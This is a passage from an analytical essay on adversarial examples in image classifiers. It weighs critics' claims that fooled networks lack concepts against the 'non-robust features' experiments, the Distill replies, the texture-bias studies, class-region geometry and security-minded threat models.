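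Marcus returns to the turtle in the appraisal's section on hype. Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu, had suggested that AI could probably automate, now or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Marcus replied, "No healthy human being would ever mistake a turtle for a rifle". This is a reasonable objection to such a sweeping claim, but the classifier that took the turtle for a rifle correctly classified unaltered prints, so it could do the one-second task unless someone deliberately interfered.

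In June 2018, Steve Lohr's New York Times article *Is There a Smarter Path to Artificial Intelligence?* cited the appraisal and repeated the turtle and parking-sign examples. In it, Michael I. Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, said that trusting such "brute force algorithms" too much was "a faith misplaced". The Las Vegas Sun reprinted the article.

### An overturned bus

Marcus made a more precise argument about concepts in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). He based it on a new study by Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and others, which found that standard networks often mislabel familiar objects in unusual positions. (Nguyen had also led the earlier work on fooling images.) In one example from the study, a network labelled a real photograph of an overturned school bus as a snowplow.

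Marcus called this "a revealing mistake". Snow often appears around snowplows, but it isn't part of what makes something a snowplow, as the plow normally is. He thought the network had failed to distinguish features that often accompany an object from features that belong to its category. On this account, the network has learned what usually appears in training pictures labeled "snowplow" but not what the word means.

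This argument is stronger than just pointing out that the network was wrong. A person who has the concept of a bus can still misidentify one in fog, so a mistake alone doesn't show that a concept is missing. A mistake is more telling if it shows that the network's use of a label never depended on what defines it. But Marcus inferred from the label that the snow had influenced the network, and didn't describe a test that would confirm this, such as replacing the background to see whether the label changed.

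He placed the bus beside the printed baseball that Athalye and colleagues had made, which a classifier labelled an espresso. The bus is more informative because nobody chose the label "snowplow", so it may reflect what the network relies on in ordinary use. Athalye and colleagues chose "espresso" and then calculated a colouring that would produce it. Their success shows that the classifier can be pushed to a wrong answer, but the label they chose, like "rifle" in the other example, reveals little about which features the classifier normally associates with that object.

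Alcorn and colleagues called the networks' understanding of school buses and fire trucks "quite naive". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded by comparing the unusual poses to Picasso paintings. Marcus replied that some of the pictures were photographs of real scenes, which a vision system would have to handle.

### Mitchell's barrier of meaning

Mitchell published her essay in the New York Times in November 2018, and an academic journal reprinted it a few months later as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019). The title comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning".

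Mitchell began with everyday errors. Her phone had transcribed "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man", and Google Translate had mistaken a pig's pen for a writing pen. She then described experiments. When researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner of a picture of a living room, vision programs suddenly mislabelled other objects in the room. Programs that played a video game at a superhuman level could no longer cope when someone changed the background colour. She turned to deliberate attacks only after these examples, and found them "even more worrisome". She mentioned minuscule changes to pictures of faces and objects, stickers on a stop sign, and a recording that sounds like background music to people but gives Siri or Alexa a hidden command.

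Mitchell used a lack of understanding to explain the attacks, rather than deducing it from them. She wrote that anyone who works with AI knows that the programs don't understand their inputs or outputs in any humanlike way, and she gave this as the reason they are open to "unexpected errors and undetectable attacks". Much of her argument's force comes from the range of failures it explains. A mistranslated pig, a living room with an elephant in it and a defaced road sign have little in common technically, but a person would have no trouble with any of them, because a person knows what pigs, rooms and signs are.

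The failures, however, may not have a common cause. Goodfellow and colleagues could explain from the weights alone why their linear classifier confused altered 3s and 7s. The classifier certainly had no concept of a number, but nobody needs that fact to explain its errors. To show that missing concepts caused the failures, someone would have to supply the concepts and check that the failures became rarer, as the Vicarious researchers did for Breakout.

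Mitchell knew that the connection was unproven. A month before the essay appeared, she, Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song had held a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute for thirty people from AI, psychology, philosophy and other fields. They asked the participants in advance whether a lack of understanding makes deep networks susceptible to adversarial examples, and whether networks can be defended against such attacks without being given humanlike understanding. Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, reported that everyone at the workshop shared the intuition that AI lacked understanding, but called the term ill-defined. She wrote only that this lack "may underlie" the limits of current systems.

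The participants listed abilities that go with understanding in people and other animals, instead of agreeing on a definition. These included a basic knowledge of objects and causes, the ability to apply a concept to a new situation, and the ability to think about one's own thinking. To test whether a machine understood the word "jump", one participant suggested checking whether it could jump when told to, point to someone else jumping, and act out a jump with two fingers. It should also jump without hitting the ceiling, and jump gently near people. An image classifier would fail such a test however well it resisted attack, because it can only choose a label.

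Mitchell's book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* came out in 2019. Kassan reviewed it for Skeptic magazine in *Ten Years Away*. According to his review, her examples include a school bus that was labelled an ostrich after an invisible change to the image, and television static and geometric patterns that networks confidently labelled as objects. In his summary, Mitchell concludes that these programs aren't learning what people think they are learning.

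An anecdote from the book, retold in another review, The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, supports that conclusion more directly. A graduate student had apparently trained a network to detect animals in photographs, but found that it was detecting blurred backgrounds, which are common in nature photographs because the camera focuses on the animal. The student identified what the network had learned instead of the intended concept, whereas the altered school bus shows that the network responds to something people can't see without showing what it is.

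The book is also more careful than the essay about cause and effect. Kassan quotes Mitchell asking whether a lack of humanlike understanding inevitably makes AI systems brittle, unreliable and vulnerable to attack. "No one knows the answer," she writes, and this "should give us all pause".

### The pictures in *Rebooting AI*

Marcus and Davis had finished the text of *Rebooting AI* by January 2019, according to their page of updates. Pages 58 to 60 contain more of the famous examples than any of the earlier essays. The book's web page of illustrations lists the turtle, the baseball, the banana with its toaster sticker, a stop sign taken for a speed limit sign, and a piggy bank taken for a tiger cat, all of which researchers had made to fool a classifier. It also lists the overturned school bus and a photograph of two women chatting on mobile phones, which comes from a study of captioning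 programs that mention objects not in the picture. So Marcus and Davis, like Marcus in his appraisal, presented attacks and natural errors together.

These pages are in the book's chapter on deep learning, more than a hundred pages before the chapter called "Trust". In an excerpt printed in The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, Marcus and Davis link the two subjects by arguing that machines with common sense that understand what is going on are far more likely to be reliable than machines that rely on statistics alone. In the accompanying interview, Marcus says a system might learn to recognise an elephant by its wrinkly skin and miss the significance of the trunk. It could then label elephants correctly but couldn't work out what an angry one would do in Times Square.

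Most of the excerpt, however, is about ordinary engineering precautions, which an engineer can take with a machine that understands nothing. If engineers expect a lift to carry half a ton, they build it to carry five tons. Bicycles have two brakes in case one fails. For the same reason, Marcus and Davis wanted self-driving cars to use lasers as well as cameras. They also complained that AI developers couldn't even guarantee that a system would work within a stated tolerance, as a maker of aircraft parts must.

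### The argument step by step

None of the four writers sets the argument out formally, and they differ in emphasis. Put together, their texts amount to roughly this:

1. Someone who grasps a concept is not misled by changes that are irrelevant to it.
2. Such changes do mislead neural networks.
3. Neural networks therefore lack the concepts that their labels stand for.
4. A system that lacks the concepts will fail in ways that people can't predict.
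5. The main danger of such systems is therefore that people will trust them too much.

The famous pictures directly support only step 2, and some support it better than others. The panda looks unchanged, and anyone can see that the printed turtle is a turtle. The striped picture is different because it contains no bus for an irrelevant change to disguise. To include it, the argument would need the further premise that someone who grasps a concept doesn't apply it to things that plainly fall outside it. The toaster sticker is weak support because it adds a large, striking object to a scene that the classifier must describe with a single label. Even for the panda, "irrelevant" means irrelevant to people, and some researchers dispute that the changes are irrelevant to the network's task.

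Step 1 is a claim about what it takes to have a concept, so no experiment on a neural network can establish it. Taken strictly, it is false, because people who have all the relevant concepts still make mistakes in fog or bad light. Marcus's discussion of the bus suggests a more plausible version: someone who has a concept may misapply it, but not in ways that ignore what defines it. On that version, natural errors such as labeling the bus a snowplow help the critics more than attacks in which the experimenter chooses which wrong label the network will give.

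If steps 1 and 2 are true, step 3 follows for the networks that researchers fooled. Extending it to deep learning in general requires a further premise, that no amount of better training would have helped, and Marcus and Goodfellow disagree about that premise. Adversarial training made the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues far more resistant to their attack, which fits their view that the fault lay largely in the training. But Marcus can accept the same result. He describes adding varied copies of the training examples as an attempt to enlarge the training space, and on that view adversarial training brought the attacked digits into that space. A fairer test would be whether a network trained to resist some kinds of change also resists kinds that were absent from its training.

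In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a network that learned what real digits look like, as well as how to tell them apart. It misread 97.5% of the attacked digits. This knowledge was a plausible candidate for what the networks were missing, but it was not enough, which makes it harder to say what they lacked. The result doesn't refute the critics, who had richer knowledge in mind, such as knowledge of objects and causes.

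Chollet and Mitchell both limit their conclusion to understanding of a human kind. That limit makes step 3 easier to defend but leaves open whether a network could have concepts of some other kind. In her workshop report, Mitchell raised the question of whether machines might be said to understand differently from humans. By 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, she was calling AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and arguing that researchers lack adequate methods to measure it. If she is right, a strange mistake is good evidence that a system doesn't think as people do, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't think at all.

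Step 4 concerns failures in ordinary use, and the attacks support it less than they seem to. Someone had to calculate the panda's perturbation, and random noise of the same size would have had almost no effect on the label. An attack therefore shows that bad inputs exist, but not that a camera is likely to encounter one by chance. The critics' evidence that failures are likely in ordinary use comes from their other examples, including the elephant in the living room, the overturned bus and the irrelevant sentences.

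Mitchell gave another example in a later essay for Science. A Tesla owner had written on Twitter that his car kept stopping abruptly at one spot for no apparent reason. He then noticed a roadside billboard showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The recognition was nearly correct, since the billboard did show a stop sign, but the car braked because its software didn't distinguish a sign in an advertisement from an instruction to drivers. This is only one driver's story, but it illustrates a missing concept more clearly than the panda example does, and it involved no attacker.

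Step 5 needs evidence about people, because a fooled classifier shows that a machine can be wrong, but not that anyone relies on it too heavily. Chollet's remark about the smiling rock gives a psychological reason to expect that people will. Mitchell pointed out that companies were increasingly using AI programs in the real world that lacked common sense. The greatest danger, she wrote, was that "we will trust them too much and give them too much autonomy", and she quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's remark that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world. According to the summary in InfoQ's *Book Review*, Marcus and Davis thought misuse was a real danger, but that the greatest danger was AI's potential for good going unrealised.

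A machine's unjustified confidence may contribute more to over-trust than its lack of concepts does. GoogLeNet labelled a panda "gibbon" with very high confidence, so an operator who checked only low-confidence labels would have missed the error. The RBF network also misclassified more than half of the digits in its test, but its confidence was so low that the same operator would have caught most of the errors. It didn't understand digits any better than GoogLeNet understood pandas. Showing operators when a machine's confidence is low would therefore remove some of the danger without giving the machine any understanding.

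The warning about trust doesn't depend on adversarial examples either. Marcus and Davis (2019) wrote in a September New York Times article, *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, that AI had "a trust problem", and they didn't mention adversarial examples. They wrote about Teslas on Autopilot that had crashed into stopped vehicles, and about an Amazon program for assessing job applicants that discriminated against women. Amazon's face-recognition system had compared the members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and found 28 matches, all of them false.

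Marcus and Davis still saw understanding as the remedy, and wanted AI systems to have a built-in grasp of time, space and causality. They illustrated what was missing with the example of Siamese cats and the baseball player Derek Jeter. A deep-learning system can easily learn to recognise both, but it lacks the knowledge that there are many Siamese cats and only one Derek Jeter, so it has no basis for flagging a photograph with two Jeters as a fake. Until developers could build systems with that kind of knowledge, Marcus and Davis wrote, the alternative was to greatly restrict what the machines were allowed to do.

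## The case that networks read real patterns people cannot see

In May 2019, six researchers at MIT argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) that standard attacks alter faint patterns that help to tell one kind of thing from another in ordinary photographs. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier can learn to use them, because training rewards right answers whether they come from faint patterns or from features people recognize, such as a cat's ears and tail. The paper disputed the critics' assumption that the changes in an adversarial example have nothing to do with what the picture shows. The critics had concluded from this assumption that a network misled by such changes lacks the concept behind its label.

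### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a classifier with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any rule that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale every feature so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

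E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than 0

E is the average over all pictures and their labels. A feature is robust if it still points to the right label, on average, after an attacker has done their worst:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ greater than 0

Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to the picture, δ is one of those changes, and "inf" means the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push this average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong label.

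Suppose, with invented numbers, that ear shape has a usefulness of 0.6 and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. A fine pattern in the fur has a usefulness of 0.3, but an attacker can lower it by 2. Ordinary training would use both features. Under attack, ear shape still scores 0.5, while the fur pattern scores −1.7. Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that a linear feature's usefulness under attack is always its original usefulness minus the limit on the attacker's changes multiplied by the feature's sensitivity.

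A feature is defined as non-robust if a small change can reverse it, whether or not people can see the feature. Because people don't notice changes that small, Ilyas and colleagues infer that people can't see non-robust features.

### A network trained on wrong labels

The main experiment tested whether the perturbations contain anything worth learning. It used CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and went like this:

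1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Pick a new label for each training photograph, and alter the photograph slightly until the network gives it that label.
3. File the altered photograph under the new label. To a person, nearly the whole collection now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network from scratch on this collection alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

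The alterations were tiny. The largest one allowed, if spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, would change each number by about 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

In one version, the researchers chose the new labels at random. In the other, they gave each image the label of the next category, so that all the birds were labeled "cat" and all the cats "deer". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

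| What the new network trained on | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, every category moved on by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network's 43.7% on CIFAR-10 is well above the 10% that guessing would score, and it is more impressive because everything visible in the training pictures was misleading. Every recognisable cat was labelled "deer", so a network that had learned what cats look like would have labelled ordinary cats "deer" and scored close to zero. The new network could only have learned "cat" from whatever the attack had added to the pictures of birds. Since it then recognised many ordinary cats, unaltered photographs of cats must contain the same thing.

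Adversarial examples may transfer from one network to another because different networks pick up the same faint patterns from the same kind of data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the collection with shifted labels. The better a design learned from it, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network also fooled ordinary networks of that design.

### Taking the patterns out

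If non-robust features cause the weakness, removing them from the training pictures should reduce it. The researchers had no list of these features, so they could not delete them directly. Instead, they used a network that had already undergone adversarial training and so presumably relied mostly on robust features. The second-to-last layer of such a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, g(x), which the last layer uses to compute the label.

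For each training photograph x, the researchers picked another photograph at random and adjusted it over 1,000 steps until its list of numbers nearly matched g(x). They gave the result x's label. The rebuilt picture should contain the features that the robust network uses for x. Any other features come from the randomly chosen photograph, so they are unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained an ordinary network on the rebuilt pictures, with no attacks during training.

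| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

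Rebuilding the pictures from an ordinary network made no useful difference, so the gain came from the robust network's features. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the 48% accuracy by no more than two points. The new network was still much less robust than one with adversarial training, and it lost about ten points of ordinary accuracy. But its design and training method were ordinary, so the weakness of ordinary networks to these attacks must come partly from the data.

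### The replies in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work, with responses. According to the overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two initially sceptical commentators independently reproduced the wrong-label experiment. The disagreements were about how to interpret the results.

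The attack might also have added faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier on the altered pictures using only ten features that he could prove were robust. With random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so robust features may account for a good part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result.) With shifted labels, it got 6.81% right, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result is stronger evidence than the 63.3% despite being lower.

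Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, until it was about 63% accurate, and collected the 18,768 training photographs it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on those photographs and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. Wallace thought the wrong labels carried information about the first network, so the second network partly copied the first. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothes as digits. A new network trained on those pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

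The MIT group accepted that copying was happening. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that a copy could do well on ordinary photographs only if the features it copied were useful there, which was their point. This seems right, though Wallace's version doesn't show whether people could see the copied features. His first network might have called a horse a frog because of a visible feature such as a green background. Only the test with shifted labels distinguishes visible features from those people can't see.

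The sharpest comment was Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He suspected that an attack that follows the gradient towards "plane" might turn a picture of a dog slightly blue, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such hints, he designed an attack that pushed one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. At each step it reduced

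L(f, x, wrong label) + average over the ten networks fᵢ of L(fᵢ, x, right label)

where L is the loss and f is the network under attack. The method fooled its target 99.3% of the time, but only 1.7% of the attacks transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% for a standard attack of the same size. The altered pictures also taught nothing about ordinary photographs. A network trained on them with shifted labels got 2.8% right, while the standard attack gave 33.2%.

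Nakkiran used an artificial task to show that adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. A network had to distinguish all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand large changes to such pictures. But when a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from about −1 to 1, was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

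Some adversarial examples exploit real patterns, and others exploit faults in the network. Engstrom and colleagues said that they had never meant to deny this, only to show that fixing the faults would not be enough. The panda example probably exploits real patterns at least in part, since the attack followed the gradient in the standard way. But that attack took one step against GoogLeNet, while the MIT experiments took many steps against a different network, so they cannot show how much of the panda's perturbation was a real gibbon pattern.

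The formal definition of a non-robust feature also drew criticism. Nakkiran called it vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features by that standard. Goh showed how to make one by mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The mixture counts as useful but not robust, although nothing fundamental about the data makes it fragile. The experiment with shifted labels rules out this trivial kind, because an attack would flip only the useless part, and the new network would then link the useful part with the wrong label. Goh's other construction is closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. It adds up many weak, fragile features into one useful feature, much as many tiny changes add up in the linear account of the panda.

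### Texture and shape

People can see some of the patterns that networks use, but give them less weight than networks do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual kind for images, on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, labelled the cat an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

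They showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to four networks, and counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50. This fits the earlier suspicion about the school-bus stripes, that networks learn parts and textures more than whole objects.

Texture is good evidence of what an ordinary photograph shows. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches nine pixels wide had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time, against 92.9% for the normal version. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time and was better at handling nearly every kind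 of distortion they tried. The reliance on texture therefore came largely from the training pictures.

Later researchers have questioned the test itself. The texture in these pictures covers the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50 chose texture more often as the background was faded in from white. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had. People also have trouble with the textures. In a user study in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), agreement scored 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

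Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting shape against texture. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a six-by-six grid, which breaks up the parts of an object as well as its outline. People kept 76% with the six-by-six grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. With the six-by-six grid, a ResNet-50 trained by newer methods kept 62%, and a newer design, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. Most of the test photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with great confidence, which may have inflated the results for networks of that kind.

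Both results can be true, because a network may follow texture when texture and shape disagree and still perform well without texture. Training can also shift a network's preference substantially toward shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports success with training modelled on how human sight develops. A network in *The Shape of Events* (2026) preferred shape almost as strongly as people do, though the researchers caution that a changed preference doesn't prove that the network relies less on texture. An essay that cites texture bias as a fixed trait of neural networks is out of date, and the finding of texture bias never implied that networks were guessing.

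### Real features or artefacts

The shifted-label experiment shows that the hidden patterns are useful for prediction. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, accepts this but denies that it settles what the patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), he argues that the debate had left out a third possibility besides signal and noise, which is that the patterns are artefacts. The method of observation produces an artefact, but the artefact can still be informative. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps to show where the sun was, though there was no flare in the scene.

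His closest technical comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon. If an engineer approximates a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up a limited number of smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. Similarly, a network's non-robust features might be by-products of how it processes pictures, and these by-products happen to correlate with the right labels.

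The patterns that networks use and people cannot see might be real. Many birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts can matter a great deal to a bird choosing a mate, so the fact that people cannot see a pattern is no reason to dismiss it.

The "riddle" in Buckner's title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green", yet people expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to find some similarities natural, because relying on them had been useful. Buckner points out that this justifies trusting the human sense of similarity but doesn't rule out other good ones, and a network may have learned one.

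He proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real features. Researchers could trace which design choices produce which features, or check whether very different methods find the same feature. They could also ask whether knowing about a feature lets people change something in the world. For example, a pattern that predicts how proteins fold might help chemists make one fold differently.

Transfer between network designs helps a little with the second check, but the networks were all trained in much the same way on the same kind of photographs, so they could share an artefact. The third check is hard to apply to photographs because changing the fur pattern or the ears in a picture of a panda does not change the panda itself.

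### How much of image space counts as a cat

In March 2026, Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli asked in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* which of all possible pictures a network would confidently call a cat. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network's "cat" region is the set of points it labels "cat" with more than 0.9 confidence.

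To explore the region, they started from random static and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in "cat" passed 0.9. They did this many times and measured how widely the results were spread:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₃₀₇₂)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₃₀₇₂²)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one of 3,072 independent directions. The formula gives 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction. It gave about 3,060 for a network that labelled 94.78% of ordinary photographs correctly, and about 10 for real photographs of one category. Another measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The paper's opening illustration compares the 3,060 with the 20, which come from different measures, but the gap is large on both.

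The proposed link with adversarial examples is that a region extending in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, so a small change can move a picture into it. In a simplified model that treats the region as an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Among 18 real networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions. Even the best had about 250, but a few samples from their smallest regions looked like horses, dogs and deer, while samples from ordinary networks look like static.

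The result also holds for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Its region for "a photo of a bedroom" spread over more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did its region for a string of random letters.

The figure of 3,060 out of 3,072 shows that almost any static is a short distance from an image that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat". It doesn't mean that the network labels nearly every picture that way. Two labels can't both have more than 0.9 confidence, so the ten regions don't overlap and can't each take up most of the space. The samples also began as static, which already varies in every direction, and a short move leaves most of that variation in place.

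### Whether the two accounts conflict

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli think that networks do, at least in part, read real patterns people cannot see. They say that accepting a network's reliance on non-robust features is a retreat from trying to make machine vision work like human vision. They also argue that robust networks do more than ignore certain features, because the whole region shrinks.

The accounts are more compatible than that suggests. A classifier that relies on a few faint patterns will accept any image that contains them, even static with the patterns added. Reliance on non-robust features could therefore be one cause of an enormous "cat" region. A classifier that also required ears, legs and fur in the right places would accept far fewer images. Researchers could test this by measuring the regions of a network trained on the MIT group's rebuilt pictures. If they were much smaller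 than an ordinary network's, the features in the data would explain at least some of the geometry. The geometric account might still be needed to explain attacks like Nakkiran's, which contain no pattern that another network can learn.

The accounts have different consequences for the claim that a fooled machine sees nothing, and the experiment with shifted labels counts directly against it. The network was responding to a pattern present in real photographs of cats, and the change that fooled it was irrelevant only by human standards. Buckner left open whether that pattern belongs to cats or to the way networks process photographs, but in either case the label was more than a guess.

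The geometric results support the critics more. A person who has the concept of a cat doesn't apply it to static, but an ordinary network will label static a cat with great confidence once the static has been slightly adjusted. This is good evidence that the network's category differs from the human one, even though it classified nearly 95% of its test photographs correctly.

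## The case that the attacks concern security, not understanding

Researchers who came to adversarial examples from computer security were more interested in who would attack a network, and how, than in what the network sees. They treated an adversarial example as the result of a search for the input on which a system does worst. Such a search can succeed against a system that works well in everyday use, so its success is poor evidence about the system's ordinary competence.

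### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose a classifier labels 95 out of 100 photographs correctly. Each photograph has a million slightly altered versions, and for each of those 95, only one version gets a wrong label. The classifier would be right 94.9999% of the time on versions picked at random, but an attacker who chooses the version can make it wrong every time.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but the 95% and the zero are realistic. The ordinary network in the MIT group's experiments labelled 95.25% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and none of them once an attacker could alter each by up to 0.5. According to *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), the share of alterations that succeed can be far too small to estimate by trying alterations at random. Robust accuracy does not measure this share. A defence that removed all but one of the successful alterations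 to every picture would still score 0%, the same as no defence.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the worst-case error as

E[ max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its right label, x′ is an altered version no further than ε from x, f(x′) is the classifier's answer, and L is the loss. An ordinary test leaves out the "max" and uses x itself. E still averages over pictures, so you can't tell from a robust accuracy of 90% which pictures are easiest to attack, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out.

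### What an attacker may change

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences rarely had a realistic one. One of the five was Goodfellow, who had led the work on the panda. They sorted attackers by what each may change:

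| Kind of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input in ways nobody can detect | No compelling one found |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input visibly, if the content survives | Cropping a pirated boxing match to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Supply anything that seems ordinary to people | A television advertisement that secretly commands a voice assistant |
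| Content-constrained input | Supply anything that carries the required content | Spam, or a working computer virus |
| Unconstrained input | Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change. Attackers might prefer a subtle change, but they could usually succeed with an obvious one. Yet well over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may alter it only slightly. Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant this as a toy problem in 2014. It was easy to score, and they hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 the best ones did not seem to.

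Papers on defences often justified themselves with the example of a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. But someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works in any light and from any angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning, so it is easier than using stickers, whether or not stickers fool actual cars. Designers of self-driving cars have to allow for missing and false signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that an impostor at a guarded door would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with the patterned glasses, since the disguise might fool the guard too.

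The simplest attack in the paper is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unaltered picture and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that defences still have this effect. It compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones, nearly always of the same or a similar design. On average, the hardened models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labelled 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

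Defences against small changes may also fail against large, crude ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence then available for handwritten digits by drawing a straight line across each digit at a random angle. People could still read the digits, but finding a line that caused a classification error took a median of only six tries.

Gilmer and colleagues note that attackers can fool a hand-written program in the same way as a neural network, and that camouflage, disguises and mirrors deceive people, as do some perturbations if the viewer is hurried. They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises against it.

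A sentry who misses a camouflaged soldier still knows what a soldier is, but the analogy to adversarial examples is imperfect because camouflage hides the soldier, while the altered panda remains in plain view. Gilmer and colleagues themselves write that invisible perturbations show the limits of comparing machine processing with human perception.

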